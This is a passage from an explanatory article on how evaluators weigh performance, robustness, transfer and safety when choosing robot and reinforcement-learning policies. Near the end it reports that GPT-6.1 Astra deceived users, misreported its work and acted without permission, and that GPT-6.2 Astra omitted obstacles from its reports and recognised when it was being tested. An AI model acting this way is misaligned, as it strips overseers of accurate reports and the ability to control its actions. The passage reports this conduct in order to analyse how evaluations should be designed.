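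Attacks of the same size can give different results. Pruning protected the Hopper policies well against two kinds of attack, including one that searches for the observation that changes the policy's output most. Its protection was weaker and less consistent against an attack guided by the agent's estimates of each state's value.

Robustness over an uncertainty set may also be weak evidence of transfer. The chi-square set can only change the probabilities of events that already happen in training. If the delivery robot never got stuck in training, the probability of getting stuck stays at zero however large δ is. A policy with the best possible robust value over a chi-square set could therefore still fail the first time something new happens. The sets that Yang and colleagues use allow new events with a probability of up to σ.

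These are limits of particular methods and uncertainty sets, but the objectives of robustness and transfer can also conflict. An agent that ignores colour will keep playing Boxing well when its boxer turns red, but it would be at a disadvantage in a new game where colour distinguishes friends from opponents. To ignore colour in one situation and use it in the other, a policy needs information about which situation it is in.

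### Performance and safety

Chen, Hu and colleagues found that policies with the same performance score can differ greatly in safety. They trained policies to open a drawer with a simulated Franka robot arm and recorded a cost related to the arm's joint limits. DR-PPO, which trains with varied physics, and SPiDR-PPO, which also penalises actions whose safety is uncertain, both reached 99.6% performance. But SPiDR-PPO stayed within the cost budget in 84% of episodes, while DR-PPO never did.

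The safer policy performed equally well, so this result does not show that safety reduces performance. DR-PPO's learning method ignores the cost, so nothing in its training favoured the safer of two equally successful ways to open the drawer. We also can't tell from the 84% figure alone whether SPiDR-PPO met its safety requirement, because the library defines the constraint as a limit on average cost, which a policy can satisfy even if some episodes exceed the budget. Someone whose robot arm would break in any of those episodes needs a stricter constraint.

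Success rates that ignore collisions have the same weakness. In *RoboPRO*, a collision means that the robot moved an object unrelated to the task by more than a centimetre, turned it by more than about 6 degrees, or pressed on furniture with more than 10 newtons. These are the results in cluttered scenes:

| Policy | Success | Success without a collision | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
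| X-VLA | 40% | 28% | 39% |
| π0 | 47% | 33% | 45% |
| π0.5 | 61% | 48% | 32% |

About a fifth of π0.5's successes and about half of its failures involved a collision, but success rates don't capture this. Stopping because of uncertainty and sweeping a bottle off the table both count as failures. On longer tasks, which chain two to four skills, π0.5's collision rate rose from 19% to 32%, and the whole increase came from failed episodes. Evaluators therefore need to report the collision rate separately.

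Of the three policies in the table, π0.5 performed best and was also the safest, and Li and colleagues conclude that competence and collision avoidance do not conflict. Three policies are weak evidence for this, and π0 both succeeded and collided more often than X-VLA. The comparison also doesn't show whether making π0.5 more cautious would lower its success rate, as it would in the extreme case of a robot that never moves.

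A safety mechanism can even improve performance. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained policies to choose both a control command and how long to wait before the next one. Longer waits are better because they require less communication. A safety shield predicts the next state. If that state would be unsafe, the shield substitutes a simple backup controller's command and the shortest possible wait.

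On a pendulum, a cart-pole and a simulated quadrotor, removing the shield shortened the average wait by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84 and made the systems less steady, so the shield was not limiting performance in these experiments. Learning a penalty for unsafe actions, a common alternative, produced waits 21–52% shorter than those of the shielded policies and a violation rate of up to 35%. Steadiness and long waits still conflict, because an agent rewarded too heavily for waiting chooses unsafe waits and repeatedly triggers the shield.

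The shield is designed to keep a system near a known balance point, where engineers can calculate a reliable backup controller. A robot in a cluttered kitchen has no comparably simple backup that works in every situation.

### The cost of policies that are easy to check

A decision tree is one of the easiest policies to check. It applies a series of tests, such as whether the pole leans more than two degrees to the left, and each series of results leads to an action. A tree with at most five yes-or-no tests on any path has no more than 32 endings, and a program can examine each in turn. A network with 64 hidden units that can each be on or off has up to 2⁶⁴ combinations.

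This simplicity has drawbacks. If the right moment to turn depends on a combination of angle and speed, a tree that tests one variable at a time can only approximate the boundary with a staircase of small steps. Trees are also hard to train directly because changing one threshold may leave the return unchanged or sharply reduce it, so a search can get stuck on a poor tree.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, avoided this difficulty by training a network first and then a tree to copy it. The tree's training focused on the states where a wrong action would do the most harm. On a version of Pong, a simpler toy version of the game and a cart-pole task, the trees performed as well as the networks. Bastani et al. also proved that the toy Pong tree never loses.

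The best tree can never outperform the best policy of any kind, but these cases show that a tree can match it. The trees in these cases all used a few meaningful variables, such as the position of the ball. A tree that had to work from a camera image, one pixel at a time, would be much less simple.

Policies written as short programs have transferred better than neural networks in some studies, at least partly because of the training conditions. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, found that programs for driving a simulated racing car transferred to new tracks more easily than networks did, which suggested that readable policies might also transfer better. Rajabpour and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, re-examined four such studies and found that networks could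 transfer equally well after simple changes to their training, including giving them the same limited observations as the programs and rewarding more cautious driving.

The waiting-time experiments show the cost of insisting on a mathematical justification for every action. Haroon and colleagues compared their learned policies with a classical rule that chooses the longest wait its stability formula allows:

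| System | Average wait, classical rule | Average wait, learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.202 s | 0.397 s |
| Cart-pole | 0.212 s | 0.308 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 0.080 s | 0.281 s |

The learned policies used waits that worked in practice even when the formula could not justify them. The shield recovers part of the guarantee because the proof has to cover only the simple backup controller. For these three systems, the researchers checked that the backup never moves a simplified model further from balance, as measured by a standard stability function.

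That check failed for a more realistic quadrotor with 12 state variables. A learned policy still kept it flying with an average wait of 0.302 seconds and never triggered the shield. An engineer who accepted only proven controllers would have had to reject that policy.

### Broad claims and affordable tests

A buyer wants to know that a robot works in any kitchen, but each condition added to that claim multiplies the number of tests needed to check it. RoboPRO can apply any combination of three visual changes and three object changes, and it can reword the instruction in five ways. Including the original wording, that makes 2⁶ × 6 = 384 conditions. The standard test runs 20 clean and 20 cluttered episodes for each of 80 tasks, so testing every condition would take about 1.2 million episodes per policy. At one minute per episode, that would take a physical robot more than two years.

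In RoboPRO, Li and colleagues tested 13 conditions on 12 tasks of medium difficulty. π0.5's success rate rose from 65% to 69% under visual changes and fell to 58% when they reworded the instructions. The blur they used was very slight, so the results support only a narrow claim about robustness to visual changes. In the mouse-battery task that Chen, Hu and colleagues used, the strongest blur reduced a version of the same model to a third of its normal performance.

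An evaluator who draws 1,000 episodes at random from all 384 conditions can estimate the average success rate to within about 3 percentage points. That sample is too small to support a claim about every condition, though, because each condition would get fewer than three episodes on average, and one in which the robot always fails could easily go unnoticed.

### When developers train on the test

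A test measures transfer only if the policy was not trained in the test environments. Among the π0.5 policies in the table of training mixtures, the one trained only on clean scenes succeeded in 23.8% of cluttered episodes, and that score measures transfer to clutter. The policies whose training included clutter succeeded in 50–55%. They are more useful, but their scores mostly measure performance in a familiar kind of scene. Listing all these scores together on a leaderboard would make them look like measures of the same ability.

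RoboPRO keeps 4,000 test instructions and a pool of objects out of its own training data. Once a benchmark is public, however, other developers can train on similar examples, or on the test examples themselves. A test can lose value even if developers use it only to choose between versions, because the winning score is partly due to luck.

The known attack on the Go program KataGo lost its value as a test once the developers trained KataGo on it, because resisting that attack no longer showed that the general weakness was gone.

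A test can remain useful after repeated use. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for a benchmark that researchers had used for years. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, but the models that did best on the old images generally did best on the new ones too. Researchers had used the old test images to compare models, not to train them, so the result is less reassuring when test data enter the training set.

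Keeping the test secret stops developers from tuning policies to it, but outsiders then can't check whether its tasks are possible or its scoring is correct. If the organisers instead generate new levels for every evaluation, they can publish the generator without letting policies memorise particular levels. Policies can still learn patterns in the generator's levels, as the CoinRun agents did when every coin was at the far end.

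## How evaluators choose between conflicting results

Suppose an engineer has three trained policies for the walking robot and can install only one. She has tested each of them on flat ground, under sideways pushes, and on stairs and gravel that were not in training. The scores are success rates in per cent:

| Policy | Nominal | Perturbed | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 50 | 45 |
| B | 88 | 62 | 55 |
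| C | 80 | 70 | 40 |

Each policy comes first on one measure, so she needs a rule for combining the measures. If she uses nominal performance alone, she picks A. Other rules would lead her to B or C, and each depends on a judgement about what matters, which she can't get from measurements.

### Weighted averages

The most familiar rule multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

Score = w₁ × nominal + w₂ × perturbed + w₃ × transfer

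The weights add up to 1. With equal weights, B scores 68.3 and the other two tie at 63.3. The weights set the rate at which the engineer would trade one measure for another, so equal weights mean giving up a point of nominal performance for a point of transfer. B wins over a wide range of weights. A overtakes B only when nominal performance gets more than 61% of the weight, and C does so only when perturbed performance gets more than 59%, assuming in each case that the other two measures split the rest equally.

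Sometimes the weights can come from data. If the robot will make 80% of its trips undisturbed on flat ground, 15% under pushes and 5% on new terrain, an average with those weights is its expected success rate in service. A has the highest rate, 85.8%, against 82.5% for B and 76.5% for C. But this average treats all failures as equally bad. If a fall on new terrain does ten times as much damage as any other, B has the lowest expected damage.

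An average also depends on the scale of each measure. Some evaluators rescale every measure so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 100. This breaks the tie between A and C, which now average 44 and 33, although neither policy has changed. High scores on some measures can also offset complete failure on another. A policy with scores of 100, 95 and 0 would average 65 and rank above both A and C.

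### Minimum thresholds

A threshold rule prevents this by setting a floor. The engineer might require a perturbed score of at least 65, which only C meets, and choose the policy with the highest nominal score among those that qualify. With a floor of 60, B would also qualify, and she would choose it for its higher nominal score. With a floor of 50, she would choose A. If she also required 50 on transfer, no policy would meet both floors, a potentially useful result that averaging cannot produce.

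Safe reinforcement learning often has the same form. In the library of Chen, Hu and colleagues, the safety-constrained tasks ask for the highest return among policies whose expected total cost stays within a budget d:

maximise J(π) subject to E[ c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T ] ≤ d

An engineer who sets a floor judges that nothing can compensate for missing it and that exceeding it earns no credit. With a floor of 65, the engineer rejects B for being 3 points short and gives up 8 points of nominal performance and 15 points of transfer. This is hard to defend if someone picked 65 arbitrarily.

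A floor makes more sense when a requirement is either met or not. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of an office robot that must keep returning to two offices, visit the break room at least once, and never enter the conference room while people are using it. Extra visits to the offices don't make up for interrupting a meeting. Some benchmarks build such a floor into the score. On Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work described in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), a submission with an invented citation scores zero on the main measure, however good the rest is.

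### Worst case and minimax regret

A cautious engineer might judge each policy by its lowest score, which is 45 for A, 55 for B and 40 for C, and choose B. This rule resembles the robust value, but takes the minimum over measures instead of environments. All three policies score lowest on transfer, so here the choice depends only on the transfer scores, and C's 70 under pushes has no effect.

Minimax regret compares each score with the best available one. The regret of a policy on a measure is the number of points it gives up by not being the best policy on that measure, and the rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

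| Policy | Nominal regret | Perturbed regret | Transfer regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| C | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

B ranks first again, but C now ranks above A, reversing their order under the worst-case rule. This rule assumes that a low score matters only if another candidate could have done better. If all the candidates do badly on stairs, each has little regret there.

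The drawback is that the choice can depend on candidates that nobody would install. Suppose a fourth policy scores 40, 90 and 30. It would lose under every rule described so far, but it raises the best perturbed score from 70 to 90. The largest regret is then 40 for A, 28 for B and 20 for C, so the engineer would now choose C.

### The Pareto set

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. B would dominate a policy with scores of 85, 60 and 50, so the engineer could discard that policy without deciding which measure matters most. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto set. A, B and C all belong to it because none of them dominates another.

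Using the Pareto set requires the fewest value judgements, but it often leaves several policies to choose from. The set also grows quickly with the number of measures. Among ten policies with unrelated scores, about three on average are undominated on two measures, five on three measures and nine on six, so an evaluator who keeps adding measures will soon be unable to eliminate any policies. Choosing the measures is also a judgement, since adding one can bring a previously dominated policy into the set.

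Some policies in the Pareto set can never have the highest weighted average. Suppose only nominal and perturbed performance count, and B had scored 86 and 59. Neither A nor C would dominate it. But A would have the highest average when the nominal weight was above 4/7, C would have it when the weight was below that, and the two would tie ahead of B at exactly 4/7. B would still be the minimax-regret choice. An engineer who looks for a good compromise by trying different weights could therefore miss B.

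### When measurement error changes the choice

These scores are only estimates. Suppose each comes from 100 independent episodes and happens to equal the true success rate. If the engineer repeated the evaluation, B would reach the floor of 65 by chance about 30% of the time, and C would miss it about 12% of the time. Her rule would pick C in roughly 63% of repetitions, B in 29% and no policy in 8%. Choosing by the equal-weight mean is not much more reliable, because B's five-point lead over each of the others is only about 1.4 standard errors.

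She could demand evidence that the true rate is above the floor by requiring the lower confidence limit to exceed 65%. C's 70 successes in 100 episodes give a one-sided 95% limit of about 62%, so C would not qualify either. It would need about 250 episodes at the same success rate. Whether to require this evidence is another value judgement. If the floor protects people from a falling robot, it seems right for the developer to take on the extra trials.

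More trials do not help if the policies being compared are tested under different conditions. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, tested two shirt-folding policies trained by imitation from the same five starting arrangements. The policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of runs. Both always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth, so using a different mix of arrangements for each policy could have created a large false difference.

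After the laboratory was reorganised, the team retested the 72% policy from four of the arrangements. It failed all eight runs, although it had previously succeeded in 13 of 20 from the same arrangements. If its true success rate were still 65%, this would happen in about one of every 4,400 eight-run tests. An engineer who tested A before such a change and B after it would mostly be comparing the laboratory before and after the change, and no decision rule could correct for that.

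### Falsifiability as a condition of entry

Falsifiability should not be added to the table as a fourth score, because it is a property of claims, not policies. Including it would let a well-worded claim make up for a policy's bad behaviour. If C's claims scored 100 points for falsifiability and B's scored 60, the equal-weight mean would be 72.5 for C and 66.3 for B. The engineer would then install C, even though neither robot's walking had changed.

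Falsifiability works better as a condition each score must meet before it enters the table. A test is not severe if a bad policy could easily have done well on it, and a score from such a test does not count under any of the rules.

Suppose the engineer learns that B's training data included the stairs and gravel used in its transfer test. Its score of 55 then doesn't measure transfer. She should replace it with a blank, not a zero, because B may still do well on new terrain. B would keep the highest equal-weight mean if its true transfer score is above 40, and the best worst-case score if it is above 45. If she requires a perturbed performance of at least 65, she would choose C whatever B's transfer score. She can use these calculations to decide whether a new transfer test is worth running and how precise it has to be.

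A vague success criterion can also make a score worthless. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recall three members of their team watching a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate for a few seconds and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two counted this as a failure and the third as a success. An operator who settles such cases one at a time may count every one as a success for the policy they favour.

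### Thresholds in aviation and driving

Regulators mostly use thresholds. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its first specifications for trustworthy artificial intelligence in aviation, which it expects to maintain the current level of safety while improving efficiency. This resembles requiring at least today's level of safety and then maximising efficiency.

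The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning but not yet reinforcement learning, which EASA plans to add to the framework later, according to Unmanned Airspace. EASA's wider guidance, a concept paper released in draft in June 2026, does include reinforcement learning. The draft also covers "Level 3" systems, or advanced automation, for which a human user may be remote or absent. As of September 2026, EASA had not yet replied to public comments on the proposed specifications, and a second proposal is to adapt them to particular areas of aviation, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

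In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes its approach to artificial intelligence as "risk-based". Risk-based thresholds can be demanding. Under older certification guidance for large aeroplanes, any catastrophic failure should have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, showing this directly would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flying for one aircraft. The threshold applies to aircraft systems as a whole, so a policy that controls part of an aircraft does not have to meet it alone, and designers can rely on backups and analysis as well as tests.

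Regulators set thresholds for approving automated driving scenario by scenario. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. Its guidance on critical situations includes a model of a careful human driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise that another car is cutting in and a further 0.75 seconds to start braking. Broadly, the system has to avoid every collision that this driver could avoid.

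Suppose another car cuts in while travelling 10 metres per second slower than the automated car. If it is 10 metres ahead, the cars collide after one second, before the model driver has begun to brake, so the collision doesn't count against the system. If it is 30 metres ahead, the model driver can brake in time, so the system must too. A good record in other scenarios can't offset a failure in this one. These requirements concern what the car does, so they apply both to a controller trained by reinforcement learning and to one that engineers wrote by hand. They cover only the scenarios that the regulation and its examiners include.

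### The release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a language model meant to carry out complex tasks without human help. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* attributes the decision to the results of alignment tests, which assess whether a system follows human intent. The model deceived users more than its predecessor did, sometimes by misreporting what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

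The model had also improved in some ways. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less inclined to give up on hard tasks. But NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that these gains were not enough. If OpenAI had used a weighted average, a large enough gain in persistence could have made up for the deception. Its decision looks more like a threshold rule, in which no gain in capability can make up for a failed requirement.

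The press accounts don't give the pass mark or the scores, however, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applied a fixed minimum or weighed the faults against the gains. Jain's remarks fit either reading. Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Jain as saying both that with safety "there's a trade-off" and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

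OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its system card, OpenAI's published account of its tests, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The model did about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, the version already on the market, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. GPT-6.1 had fallen short on honest reporting, among other areas. OpenAI therefore did not require a new model to match the old one on every measure before releasing it.

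The system card also notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test could pass one it would otherwise fail, so a pass is weaker evidence than a pass by a model that can't recognise tests.

OpenAI also sets thresholds for capability. *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Crossing this threshold did not block the release, but it required OpenAI to add stronger safeguards, whereas in a weighted average the same ability would only have raised the model's score.

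### One score or a profile

A leaderboard reduces each policy to one number, which helps a buyer who has twenty candidates and can't study hundreds of results for each. A single score also limits what developers can advertise. Each of the three walking policies leads on one measure, so if evaluators reported only a profile, all three developers could truthfully claim a first place. A longer profile gives developers more results to choose from. If an evaluator tested 20 equally good policies under 200 perturbation settings, each policy would come first in about 10 settings by luck.

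A single number can hide differences in what was measured. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. IBTimes UK points out that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard left out nine tasks that had used a fallback model. If Astra averaged 60 overall but scored 100 on those nine tasks, its average on the other 113 would be 56.8, and more than half of its lead would disappear.

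Profiles also help developers find what to fix. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested three policies, again trained by imitation, that used two robot arms to flip a pancake and serve it on a plate. The weakest succeeded in 4 of 23 runs, but it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time. It usually failed only when lifting the pancake afterwards. A developer would work on the lifting, while a café owner would still care mainly about the 17% success rate.

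Even a count of failures at each step doesn't show how smoothly a robot moves. In the same study, two runs of one bowl-pushing policy both succeeded, but one was far jerkier, with a smoothness score of −11.13 against −2.72 (scores closer to zero mean smoother movement). Jerky movement could matter a great deal to someone working beside the arm.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate chapters on robustness, hallucinations and alignment, each divided further. A single average of their results could easily have hidden the kind of fault that stopped GPT-6.1.

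Evaluators can publish both a ranking and every score used to produce it. If they also fix the decision rule before the tests, buyers get a ranking that developers can't adjust afterwards. If evaluators added the range of weights over which the top-ranked policy stays the same, readers with other priorities would be able to tell whether they should choose a different one.
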